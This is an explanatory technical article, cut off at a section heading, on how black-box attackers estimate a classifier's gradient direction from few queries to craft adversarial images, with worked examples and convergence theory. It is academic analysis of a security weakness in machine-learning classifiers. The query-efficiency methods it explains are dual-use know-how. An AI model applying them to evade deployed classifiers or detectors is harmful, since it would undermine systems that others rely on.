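# Estimating a gradient's direction from few queries in black-box adversarial attacks

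## What is the gradient estimation problem?

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each possible label. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The best-known methods for making adversarial examples calculate a gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and change the pixels accordingly. That calculation needs access to the model's internals. An attacker who can only submit pictures and see the outputs has to estimate the gradient's direction from those outputs, and each query takes time or costs money. The gradient estimation problem is to find a good direction from few queries.

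### Attacking by raising the loss

The loss, L(x, y), measures the classifier's error on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Raising the loss lowers the probability of the correct label until another label becomes more probable.

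The attacker may not change the picture at will, since a large enough change would simply produce a picture of something else. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, write the task as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and ε is the perturbation limit. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, so it lowers the loss for that label instead.

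The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Limits on the two norms allow different attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 lets an attacker change every value by 0.05. In a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, doing so gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 26, whereas Ilyas and colleagues give 4 as a typical ℓ2 limit. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can instead concentrate the change in a small patch, altering individual values by more than the ℓ∞ limit allows.

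Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search within the limit. (The attacker climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that stuck.) The true gradient g* is the list of the loss's rates of change with respect to each of the d input values, at the current input. Each step of PGD has the form

new x′ = Π(old x′ + η s)

where η is the step size and s is the direction, among those of size one in the chosen norm, that has the largest inner product with g*. Under ℓ2, s is the gradient divided by its length. Under ℓ∞, s keeps only the sign of each component, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. The operation Π then moves the result to the nearest permitted input. With an ℓ∞ limit that just means clipping any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original.

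In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different inputs but at very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This remains a conjecture, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. For models whose gradients researchers could not see, one obvious plan was therefore to run PGD with an estimate of g*.

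### Probing the loss without seeing the gradient

An attacker with full access to a neural network gets g* from backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers and yields all d components in one pass. Researchers call this the white-box setting. In the black-box setting the attacker has no view of the layers. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, define black-box access as the ability to submit any input and receive the predicted probabilities. From the probabilities the attacker can compute the loss, so each submission amounts to one evaluation of L, which is what "query" means here. (Some services return only the winning label, which makes for a harder problem.)

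The attacker can make only a limited number of queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sets limits on both the perturbation and the number of queries, and counts the attack as a failure if the queries run out before it succeeds. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) both describe random search as the other common approach besides gradient estimation. In random search, the attacker tries a change and keeps it if the score moves the right way, without estimating g*.

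The tool for estimating a gradient from loss values is the finite difference. The attacker picks a direction v, which is a list of d numbers with length one, and evaluates the loss at x and at a point a small distance δ away along v:

[L(x + δv) − L(x)] / δ ≈ ⟨g*, v⟩

The right-hand side is the directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes along v, and it equals the inner product of v with the true gradient. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so the two sides agree in the limit as δ approaches zero. In practice, rounding and noise in the returned values limit how small δ can be. A two-sided version divides L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) by 2δ. Its error shrinks with the square of δ, but it takes two new queries for each direction, while the one-sided version takes one and reuses L(x).

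One finite difference gives one number, the component of g* along v. To get the whole gradient, the attacker can let v be each coordinate axis in turn, changing one pixel value at a time. A 299×299 picture with three colour channels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 pixel values, so one-sided differences need 268,203 altered queries plus one at the original picture, or 268,204 in all. Two-sided differences need 536,406. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives this count for Inception-v3, a network that classifies pictures of this size from the ImageNet collection, and reports that one evaluation takes tens of milliseconds on a graphics processor. At ten milliseconds each, one after another, the two-sided queries for a single gradient would take about an hour and a half. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018 for one commercial image-labelling service, $2.40 per thousand queries,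 the one-sided version would cost about $640.

Each gradient estimate is used for only one step of PGD. The step changes the input, which changes the gradient, so the next step needs a new estimate. Chen and colleagues expected an attack to need hundreds of estimates.

### Definition 1

An attacker with a few thousand queries therefore has to work with a poor estimate, and needs to know what makes one poor estimate better than another. Definition 1 of *Prior Convictions* answers this. Take an input x with label y, and let g* be the gradient of L with respect to the input at that point. The problem is to find a unit vector ĝ that makes

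E[ĝᵀg*]

as large as possible, given a limited number of queries to the loss, where later queries may depend on the answers to earlier ones. The expression ĝᵀg* is the inner product of the estimate with the true gradient.

The criterion uses the inner product because moving a small distance η along ĝ raises the loss by about η times ĝᵀg*. Ilyas and colleagues take this criterion from the general theory of continuous optimisation, where a direction is useful if its inner product with the gradient is large enough. They do not derive it from data about which attacks succeed.

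The estimate ĝ must be a unit vector because an attacker could otherwise double the score by doubling ĝ, without learning anything new about the loss. PGD does not use the estimate's length anyway, since it rescales the direction and moves by a step size chosen separately. The score also depends on the length of g*, but that length is constant at a given input. Dividing the inner product by it gives the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g*, called the alignment and written γ. The alignment runs from −1 (straight downhill) through 0 (a right angle, so no first-order gain) to 1 (the exact direction). At a single input, maximising the expected inner product is the same as maximising the expected alignment. The two can differ when averaged over many pictures, because raw inner products give more weight to pictures with longer gradients.

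Alignment fits ℓ2 attacks exactly but ℓ∞ attacks less well, because an ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the estimate's components. Suppose g* = (3, 4, 0) and the estimate points along (1, 1, 0). The alignment is 0.99, but the signs are all correct. Alignment is still informative for an ℓ∞ attack, though it is not quite the quantity that an ℓ∞ step depends on.

The expectation E is only over the randomness of the estimation algorithm, typically its random choice of directions to probe. The picture, its label, the model and hence g* stay fixed. Runs may differ in how useful their directions are, and the definition averages the algorithm's performance over them.

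The problem is hard because the queries are limited. With d + 1 queries and exact answers, the attacker can recover g* completely, but the interesting case has far fewer queries. In their ℓ∞ experiments on ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues gave the baseline method 100 queries per estimate, about one for every 2,700 input values. "Adaptive" means that the attacker need not choose all the queries in advance. If the first few show a steep slope in one part of the picture, the attacker can use the next few to examine that part more closely.

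### A gradient with three components

For example, suppose a model has three input values and its true gradient is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The attacker does not know this gradient.

Suppose the true gradient g* is (3, 4, 0). The attacker queries the loss at the starting point and a small distance along the first axis, and measures a slope of 3. These two queries give no information about the other two axes, so the sensible estimate is ĝ = (1, 0, 0). Its inner product with g* is 3, and dividing by the length of g*, which is 5, gives an alignment of 0.6. A third query, along the second axis, gives a slope of 4. The estimate becomes (3, 4, 0), rescaled to (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the alignment rises to 1. A query along the third axis would not improve the estimate, because the gradient has no component there.

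The attacker cannot tell from the queries alone how good the estimate is, because alignment depends on the length of the whole gradient, including the part not yet probed. The two probes returned 3 and 4, which gave the estimate (0.6, 0.8, 0). They would have returned the same values if the true gradient were (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and the estimate's alignment with that gradient would be only 5/13, or 0.38. Ilyas and colleagues explain this with linear equations. Each probe supplies one equation about g*, and with fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many gradients satisfy them all.

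Suppose an algorithm picks one of the three axes at random, probes it, and returns that axis, reversed if the slope is negative. Its alignment with the gradient is 0.6, 0.8 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected alignment is 0.47. An attacker who somehow knew to probe along (0.6, 0.8, 0) would have reached an alignment of 1 with a single probe. A probe's usefulness depends on its direction, so any advance knowledge about the gradient is valuable.

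### From coordinates to a definition

Some early query attacks did not use gradients. Ilyas and colleagues mention a 2016 attack that used a genetic algorithm to evolve malicious PDF files until they evaded a malware detector, and a 2017 attack on neural networks that greedily altered individual pixels. They credit Chen and colleagues with the first black-box attack to use finite differences and gradient-based optimisation.

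That attack, ZOO, did not pay for full gradients. In each iteration it picked 128 coordinates, estimated the slope along each with a two-sided difference, and updated only those. Against Inception-v3 it also worked with a coarse 32×32 alteration that it enlarged to fit the picture. With a cap of 1,500 iterations it fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 test pictures. At most that comes to 192,000 estimated slopes, or roughly 384,000 queries, so an entire attack cost less than one complete two-sided gradient. Targeted attacks were far dearer: the one that Chen and colleagues ran on a picture of a bagel, to have it classified as a grand piano, first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after some 3.9 million queries. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, later put ZOO's average on ImageNet above two million. (They list it at 2d queries per iteration, which is the price of the full-gradient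 version that Chen and colleagues rejected as too expensive.)

The next attacks stopped probing along coordinates. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)*, a preprint of December 2017, used natural evolution strategies (NES), which here means taking finite differences along random directions that each change every pixel at once. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) also replaced ZOO's coordinate-wise estimates with random directions. In the published version of the NES work, Ilyas and colleagues reported that targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number needed for one coordinate-wise gradient. They claimed an improvement of two to three orders of magnitude over earlier gradient estimation, but acknowledged that they had no direct comparison with ZOO, which measures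 perturbations in ℓ2 and runs on a fixed budget.

Comparisons like this one combine the effects of the norm, the optimiser, the stopping rule and the quality of the gradient estimate. *Prior Convictions*, also from 2018, isolated the quality of the estimate by stating Definition 1. Under that definition, coordinate-wise differences and NES are two methods for solving the same problem, and a researcher can score both on a model whose true gradient is available, although a real attacker could not. Ilyas and colleagues did this for NES and their own method, tracking how well each one's estimates matched the true gradient during attacks on 100 images. Both methods are still in use, and are among the six query attacks adapted in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026).

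## How closely must the estimate align with the true gradient?

Definition 1 ranks estimates but sets no minimum alignment. Whether an alignment of only 0.02 is enough to fool the classifier depends heavily on the number of steps. A single-step attack needs a fairly good direction, but a very poor one can suffice if the attack takes many steps. The number of steps needed grows with the inverse square of the alignment.

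### What one step needs

Suppose that the loss is exactly linear in the neighbourhood of the picture. A step of ℓ2 length ε along the unit vector ĝ then raises the loss by εγ‖g*‖₂, where ‖g*‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length. If the label changes once the loss has risen by Δ, one step succeeds when

γ ≥ Δ / (ε‖g*‖₂)

The required alignment is the distance an attacker would have to move with the exact gradient, Δ/‖g*‖₂, divided by the perturbation limit. If a tenth of the permitted change would be enough with the exact gradient, an alignment of 0.1 is enough when the attacker uses the full permitted change. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) uses the same linear approximation to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, and concludes that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable. By the formula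 above, attacks on these images can also succeed with less accurate gradient estimates.

The size of Δ is less definite than it appears in the formula. The correct label always ranks first while its probability is above 1/2, which corresponds to a cross-entropy loss below 0.69. With 1,000 possible labels, it cannot rank first once its probability is below 1/1,000, which corresponds to a loss above 6.9. Between these two losses, whether it ranks first depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels.

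The straight-line assumption can also be misleading, because cross-entropy is nearly flat where the classifier is confident and steepens as confidence drops. Take a classifier with two labels that gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Its loss has to rise by 0.59 to reach the decision boundary. At the initial slope, that would require the log-odds of the correct label to fall by 5.9, but they only have to fall by 2.2. If the log-odds change linearly along the step, the formula overestimates the required alignment by a factor of 2.7.

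Under an ℓ∞ limit, the step adds ε or −ε to every pixel value according to the signs of the estimate. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, write the directional derivative along such a step as a sum over the components whose signs are right minus a sum over those whose signs are wrong. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm ‖g*‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the components, gives a normalised inner product between −1 and 1:

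ρ = (Σ_right |g*ᵢ| − Σ_wrong |g*ᵢ|) / ‖g*‖₁

The step raises the loss by ερ‖g*‖₁, so one step succeeds when ρ ≥ Δ/(ε‖g*‖₁). Large gradient components affect ρ more than small ones. If g* = (3, 4, 12) and the estimate has the wrong sign for the first two components, then ρ = (12 − 3 − 4)/19 ≈ 0.26, so the loss still rises.

Both formulas are cases of a result in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). To first order, the best step of size ε raises the loss by ε times the gradient's dual norm, which is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 limit and the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ limit. Their experiments strongly suggested that the first-order term dominated for steps of realistic size, although this is not guaranteed.

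Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove that, for many standard architectures before training, the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows as the square root of the number of inputs. The pattern persisted after training in their experiments, though strong regularisation weakened it. So if Δ and the permitted change per pixel stay the same, the required ρ falls as 1/√d, and larger pictures can tolerate worse estimates. (Random probing also provides less alignment on larger pictures, as the next section explains.)

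### How many signs must be right?

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how well a single ℓ∞ step works when only some of the gradient's signs are known. They calculated the true gradient for each of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. They then kept the correct sign for a chosen percentage of the components, set the remaining signs to +1 or −1 at random, and took one step with ε = 0.05. When they kept a random 20% of the signs, the network misclassified more than 60% of the pictures.

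A step that is "20% correct" has about 60% of its signs in agreement with the gradient, because half of the remaining 80%, which are random, are right by luck. The normalised inner product ρ is still about 0.2, since the right and wrong random signs cancel on average. With 268,203 components, ρ varies between runs by only about 0.002 if the component sizes follow a bell curve.

In a linear model, a step with ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05 raises the loss as much as a step with every sign right and ε = 0.01. The experiment therefore largely measures how loose a limit of 0.05 is for that network.

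The 60% figure overstates the effect of alignment. It counts all 1,000 pictures, including any that the network misclassified before the attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, who repeated the experiment, counted only pictures that their network had classified correctly, which for ImageNet was 792 out of 1,000. If the original network made as many errors, and those pictures stayed misclassified, then the attack succeeded on about half of the pictures that were classified correctly beforehand. Noise with entirely random signs, which carries no information about the gradient, would also succeed on some of these. The effect of alignment is therefore the difference between the rate at 20% and the rate at 0%.

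The repeat covered handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures (CIFAR10) and ImageNet. Getting the signs of the largest 30% of components right gave a misclassification rate of about 70% on all three datasets. Such an estimate is much better than "30%" suggests, because the largest components account for a disproportionate share of the ℓ1 norm. If the component sizes follow a bell curve, the top 30% account for 58% of the norm, which puts ρ near 0.6.

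Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also ran the test with ℓ2 limits, and success on MNIST and CIFAR10 dropped significantly. The one-step formula predicts a drop because their ℓ2 limit of 3 on MNIST, spread evenly over 784 pixels, allows a change of 0.11 per pixel, compared with 0.3 in the ℓ∞ test. The same signs therefore raise the loss by only about a third as much.

### Adding up poor steps

An attacker who makes 100 random probes of a 299×299 picture gets an alignment of about 0.02, far below 0.2. Ilyas and colleagues inferred from their single-step result that repeated steps with very imperfect estimates would probably succeed too. A linear model shows why that is plausible and what the drawback is.

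Let every step have length η and alignment γ. Each step then moves ηγ in the direction of the gradient, and nearly η in some direction at right angles to it. Over T steps the useful parts add up to Tηγ. If the sideways parts are random and independent, they mostly cancel and add up to only about η√T. The alignment of the total movement is

γ√T / √(1 + (T − 1)γ²)

With γ = 0.02, the total after 100 steps has an alignment of 0.196, about the same as in the sign experiment. After 2,500 steps it is 0.71. As long as this alignment is small, it grows as γ√T, so halving γ means taking four times as many steps to reach the same alignment.

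The errors cancel only if they are independent from step to step. An attacker who reused the same wrong direction at every step would still have an alignment of 0.02 after 2,500 steps. The calculation also assumes that g* is constant, which holds only briefly in a real attack.

### The angle condition

Optimisation theory allows the gradient to change from step to step. It usually concerns minimising a function f, and an attacker can apply it by taking f to be minus the loss. The basic assumption is smoothness: there is a constant β such that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. (Most papers call this constant L, which here stands for the loss.)

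The textbook chapter *Line Search Methods* presents Zoutendijk's theorem on methods that choose a direction and then search along it for a step length. The theorem requires the step length to meet the two Wolfe conditions. Restated for raising the loss, the first condition is that the gain must be at least a small fraction c₁ of what it would be if the initial slope held for the whole step. The second is that the slope along the direction must have fallen to a fraction c₂ of its initial value or less by the end of the step. A typical c₁ is 0.0001, and c₂ may be 0.9.

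The proof is short. The slope at the start is γ‖g*‖₂. Since the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, the slope cannot fall to the fraction c₂ until the step has covered a distance of at least (1 − c₂)γ‖g*‖₂/β. The first condition then guarantees a gain of at least c₁ times that distance times the slope, which comes to

c₁(1 − c₂) γ²‖g*‖₂² / β

If the loss has an upper bound, its total increase is limited, so the sum of γ²‖g*‖₂² over all steps must be finite. If γ also stays above some fixed positive number, the gradient's length must shrink to zero. This requirement on γ is the angle condition, which means that the direction must stay a fixed amount away from a right angle with the gradient.

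Any positive lower bound on the alignment γ satisfies the convergence condition, whether it is 0.02 or 0.00002, so the condition offers no practical threshold for an attacker with a limited number of queries. The proof doesn't even need a fixed lower bound. If γ declines like 1/√t at step t, the sum of γ² is still infinite, and the gradient's length must come arbitrarily close to zero. If γ declines like 1/t, the sum is finite and the search can stall where the gradient is not zero.

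*Line Search Methods* describes another way to relax the requirement. If every m-th step follows the exact gradient, and no other step worsens the objective, the gradient's length again comes arbitrarily close to zero. An attacker could in principle alternate between estimates that use many queries and estimates that use few.

### Why progress depends on the square

Smoothness alone is enough to show how much one step can gain. For a step of length η along ĝ, it guarantees that

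new loss ≥ old loss + ηγ‖g*‖₂ − βη²/2

The middle term is the gain promised by the slope, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. The guaranteed gain is greatest when η = γ‖g*‖₂/β, where it equals

γ²‖g*‖₂² / (2β)

Poor alignment reduces the gain from a step in two ways. The slope along the estimated direction is gentler, and curvature therefore cancels the gain sooner, which shortens the safe step.

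If the gradient has length 5 and β = 10, the best step along its exact direction has length 0.5 and gains at least 1.25. With γ = 0.02, the best step has length 0.01 and its guaranteed gain is 0.0005, which is 2,500 times smaller.

The square appears even when the progress is calculated exactly rather than bounded. Suppose f is a round bowl, equal to β/2 times the squared distance from its lowest point. The best step along a direction removes the part of the remaining distance that lies along that direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance is then 1 − γ² times what it was, so the step reduces f by exactly a fraction γ².

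An attacker does not know γ but can choose the step length without it. The best length is the slope along ĝ divided by β, and the attacker can measure that slope with one more finite difference. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) uses this step length, with an upper estimate of β where the true value is unknown.

Ordinary PGD instead moves by a fixed η, regardless of the slope. The inequality then guarantees a gain only if γ > βη/(2‖g*‖₂), a threshold that a measured step size avoids. In the example, a fixed step of 0.05 needs an alignment above 0.05 to guarantee a gain, so with γ = 0.02 the step could lower the loss.

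For sign steps, the same calculation applies with ρ in place of γ. A vector of d signs has squared length d, so the guaranteed gain is at most ρ²‖g*‖₁²/(2βd), which again scales with the square of the alignment.

### How many steps the theory allows for

The gain per step measures how fast the attack progresses at a given steepness. To get a number of steps from it, theorists need an assumption that relates steepness to the remaining distance, usually convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where the gradient of such a function is zero is a global minimum.

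Cheng and colleagues analyse their method under this assumption. Write eₜ for the amount by which f at step t exceeds its minimum, and Aₜ for the expected squared alignment at step t, given everything that happened before. The constant β′ equals β when the attacker knows β exactly, and is otherwise somewhat larger. R is the greatest distance from the minimum to any point that is at least as good as the starting point. Their Theorem 1 is

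E[e_T] ≤ 2β′R² Σₜ E[1/Aₜ] / (T(T + 1))

where the sum runs over the T steps. If Aₜ is never below some constant a, the bound simplifies to 2β′R²/(a(T + 1)). With γ = 0.02 at every step, a is 0.0004, and the attacker needs 2,500 times as many steps as with the exact gradient to get the same guarantee.

The bound averages the reciprocals of the squared alignments, so it is larger when alignment varies between steps than when it is constant with the same average. For example, if one run has a squared alignment of 0.0004 at every step and another alternates between 0.0007 and 0.0001, their averages are equal, but the second run's bound is 2.3 times as large. A single step with no alignment makes the bound infinite. This is a weakness of the bound, because the method would measure a slope of zero at that step and stay where it was.

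Theorem 2 makes the stronger assumption that f is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least μ. It states that

E[e_T / exp(−(μ/β′) Σₜ Aₜ)] ≤ e₀

Here only the sum of the squared alignments matters, and the remaining excess shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−(μ/β′) Σₜ Aₜ). Cheng and colleagues call this a rough reading because the theorem bounds the average of a ratio, not the average excess itself. The two coincide when the expected alignment never falls below a constant a, and the average excess is then at most e₀ exp(−μaT/β′).

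Could a better analysis or a cleverer step length remove the square? Uschmajew and Vandereycken (2022), in *A Note on the Optimal Convergence Rate of Descent Methods*, show that in the worst case it could not. They study a fixed step rule for strongly convex functions, and write θ for the angle between the direction and the gradient, so that cos θ = γ. With the best step size, each step multiplies the excess by at most

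((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))², where κ = (β/μ)(1 + sin θ)/(1 − sin θ)

No better factor is possible under these assumptions, even if the attacker searches along the direction for the best length of every step. When γ is small, (1 + sin θ)/(1 − sin θ) is close to 4/γ², and the whole factor is close to 1 − (μ/β)γ². This agrees with Theorem 2 of Cheng and colleagues, and the best step length again approaches γ‖g*‖₂/β.

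If β is ten times μ, halving the excess takes at most two steps with the exact gradient and about 17,000 with γ = 0.02.

These guarantees assume a known angle and a known relation between the lengths of the estimate and the gradient. Uschmajew and Vandereycken also treat the more realistic case where only bounds are known. If the estimate's length is between c₁ and c₂ times the gradient's (these are not the Wolfe constants above), κ grows by a further factor of c₂/c₁. Knowing the gradient's length only roughly can therefore add as many steps as poor alignment does.

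### Small errors and useful directions

Numerical analysts often describe the error in an inexact gradient by its relative size r, which is the length of the difference between the estimate and the true gradient, divided by the length of the true gradient. Requiring r to be small is misleading for query attacks.

Gratton, Toint and Tröltzsch (2012), in *How much gradient noise does a gradient-based linesearch method tolerate?*, prove that an estimate has an alignment of at least γ whenever

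r ≤ (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

To guarantee an alignment of 0.02, the error must be at most 96% of the gradient's length. Most estimates with an alignment of 0.02 have a larger error than this. For example, the projection estimator returns the part of the true gradient that lies in the span of the probed directions. Its error is at right angles to the estimate, so by Pythagoras' theorem r = √(1 − γ²), which is 0.9998 when γ = 0.02. A vector of zeros would have an error of 1, so the projection estimate has almost the same error as no estimate at all, although by the results above it makes steady progress.

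| Alignment γ | Angle with the gradient | Guaranteed gain per step, relative to the exact gradient | Error r of a projection estimate | Largest r that the condition allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 88.9° | 0.0004 | 0.9998 | 0.96 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its proof loses precision by combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. One step assumes that the error points directly against the gradient, which minimises the inner product. Another assumes that it points along the gradient, which maximises the estimate's length. For an error r times as long as the gradient, the alignment is lowest when the estimate is perpendicular to the error, where it equals √(1 − r²). If the error is 96% of the gradient's length, the alignment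 is therefore at least about 0.28, whereas the condition guarantees only 0.02.

Relative error also depends on the estimate's length, which PGD discards. If g* = (3, 4, 0) and the estimate is (30, 40, 0), the relative error is 9 even though the alignment is perfect.

In high dimensions, an estimate can point uphill almost every time and still be barely aligned with the gradient. Gratton and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a gradient with random Gaussian noise still points uphill. For plain gradient steps, this probability is 99% when the noise in each component has a standard deviation of 0.43 times the length of the whole gradient. On an image with 268,203 values, the noise vector is then about 220 times as long as the gradient. Nearly all of the noise is at right angles to the gradient, so it rarely turns the estimate downhill, but it reduces the typical alignment to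 about 0.0045.

Gratton and colleagues themselves call a related bound, for methods that rescale the gradient using curvature, too strict on average. In a wing-design problem, the real errors violated this bound at every point they sampled. The version that assumes random noise predicted trouble in only one range of designs, where optimisation packages had earlier returned scattered answers.

More recent work closes much of the distance between error conditions and angle conditions. Vernimmen and Glineur (2025), in *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions*, prove that gradient descent converges for any r below 1, provided that the step size is less than 2/(1 + r) in units of 1/β. Write h for the step size in those units. For h below 3/(2(1 + r)), the smallest squared gradient length seen in N steps is at most

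β e₀ / (Nh(1 − r) + ½)

where e₀ is the initial excess. A projection estimate with γ = 0.02 has r = 0.9998 and so qualifies, if only just. For small γ, the quantity 1 − r is close to γ²/2, which makes the guaranteed progress proportional to γ² once again. An error-based theory can therefore accommodate very poor estimates, as long as it remains precise when r is close to 1.

Vernimmen and Glineur also examined which errors are most harmful. For short steps, the worst error shrinks the estimate, and for long steps it stretches it. Both have the same effect as a badly chosen step size, which an attacker can correct by measuring the slope. Near the best step size, their numerical results suggest that the worst error turns the estimate away from the gradient. For a gradient (a, 0), their example is the estimate ((1 − r²)a, r√(1 − r²)a). They describe its error as perpendicular to the gradient,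 but by this formula it is perpendicular to the estimate, as it is for a projection. On this evidence, the worst case realistically models the geometry of a projection estimate, at least for one step.

### Convex theory and non-convex attacks

The convergence theorems assume unconstrained minimisation of a smooth convex function. An attack meets almost none of these assumptions, because it maximises a neural network's loss inside a small region.

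The negative of a deep network's loss is not convex, so a vanishing gradient may mean a poor local maximum of the loss or a flat stretch. Cheng and colleagues leave the non-convex case to future work because alignment can depend on the history of the run. If the estimates tend to be worst where the gradient is longest, average alignment is a poor measure of progress. A constant lower bound a on the expected squared alignment removes this obstacle. The guarantee for a single step needs only smoothness, and summing it over T steps shows that the average squared gradient length is at most 2β′ times the available rise in the loss, divided by aT. Like Zoutendijk's theorem, this result concerns only how flat the loss becomes and does not imply that the label will change.

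The smoothness assumption is itself doubtful. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The gradient can jump where a ReLU's input crosses zero. When it does, no finite β holds exactly, though a finite β may still describe the average behaviour over the distances that matter.

Once pixels reach the perturbation limit, alignment with the full gradient can overstate how useful an estimate is. Suppose g* = (3, 4) and the first pixel value is already at its upper limit. An estimate of (1, 0) has an alignment of 0.6 with the gradient, but clipping cancels the entire step. Clipping does not affect a step along (0, 1), which has an alignment of 0.8. Late in an ℓ∞ attack, when many pixel values are at their limits, γ can come largely from components that the attacker can no longer use. The relevant quantity would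 be alignment with the components along which the attacker can still move, which Definition 1 does not measure.

However, an attacker rarely needs what the theorems guarantee. The attack ends when the label changes, which may happen long before the loss reaches any maximum. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly similarly argue that the attacker wants a helpful sign vector quickly and doesn't need the best one. Over such a short distance, the linear model may be the better guide. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched their experiments, and that penalising large gradients during training helped protect networks even against multi-step attacks. If the loss is close to linear throughout the permitted region, the attacker can ignore β and apply the one-step threshold to the total movement. The number of steps needed is then about (γ₁/γ)², where γ₁ is the alignment that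 a single full-length step would require. For a picture with γ₁ = 0.2, estimates with an alignment of 0.02 would take a little over 100 steps.

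## How much alignment can a given number of queries buy?

If the returned values are exact and the attacker knows nothing about the gradient's direction, probing q directions out of d gives an expected squared alignment of q/d. No choice of directions improves on that. For a 299×299 colour picture, 100 directions give an alignment of about 0.019, and reaching 0.2 takes about 10,700 directions.

### Too few equations

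Suppose the attacker probes q directions u₁, …, u_q at one input and gets the exact readings yᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, g*⟩. Let A be the matrix with q rows and d columns whose rows are the probed directions. The equations together are then

A g* = y

which is how Ilyas and colleagues write the problem. When q is less than d, the system is underdetermined. The readings settle the part of g* that lies in the span of the probed directions (the set of all their weighted sums) and leave the rest open, because adding a vector at right angles to every probe changes none of the readings.

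The q readings cost q + 1 loss queries with one-sided differences and 2q with two-sided ones.

The part of g* inside the span is its projection, written Pg*. The attacker can calculate it from the readings alone:

Pg* = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

AAᵀ is the Gram matrix, a q × q table of the inner products between the probes. If the probes are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other), the Gram matrix is the identity and the formula reduces to y₁u₁ + … + y_q u_q. Otherwise, the inverse of the Gram matrix corrects for the overlap between probes.

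For example, let g* = (3, 4, 12), and let the attacker probe along (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The readings are 3 and 5. Weighting each direction by its reading gives (6, 4, 0), which counts the first axis twice and has an alignment of 0.36. The Gram matrix correction changes the weights to 0 and 5, which gives (3, 4, 0). This is the exact projection of g* onto the plane of the two probes, and its alignment is 5/13, or 0.38.

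### Why the projection is the best direction

For any unit vector v in the span, ⟨v, g*⟩ = ⟨v, Pg*⟩, because the unprobed part of the gradient, g* − Pg*, is orthogonal to v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖Pg*‖₂, with equality only when v points along Pg*. The best alignment available in the span is therefore ‖Pg*‖₂/‖g*‖₂. With orthonormal probes, its square is the sum of the squared cosines between g* and each probe. Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019) prove this as Proposition 1 of *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*.

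The projection Pg* maximises the expected alignment if the attacker has no reason to prefer either sign for w, the unprobed part of g*. The readings fit Pg* + w and Pg* − w equally well, so a component along w adds as much alignment in one case as it subtracts in the other. Since the estimate must have length one, including that component also shrinks the component along Pg*, which lowers the expected alignment.

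Squared alignment needs more care because it gives the same score to a direction and its opposite. If the input has two values and a single probe returns almost zero, nearly all of the gradient is perpendicular to the probe. The perpendicular direction then has a squared alignment close to 1, but the attacker does not know which way along it is uphill. Cheng and colleagues deal with this by counting the queries needed to find out, since using a direction outside the span of the existing probes requires another probe to measure the slope along it. The gradient's projection onto the enlarged span is then at least as good as the new direction by itself.

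### Why q probes give q/d

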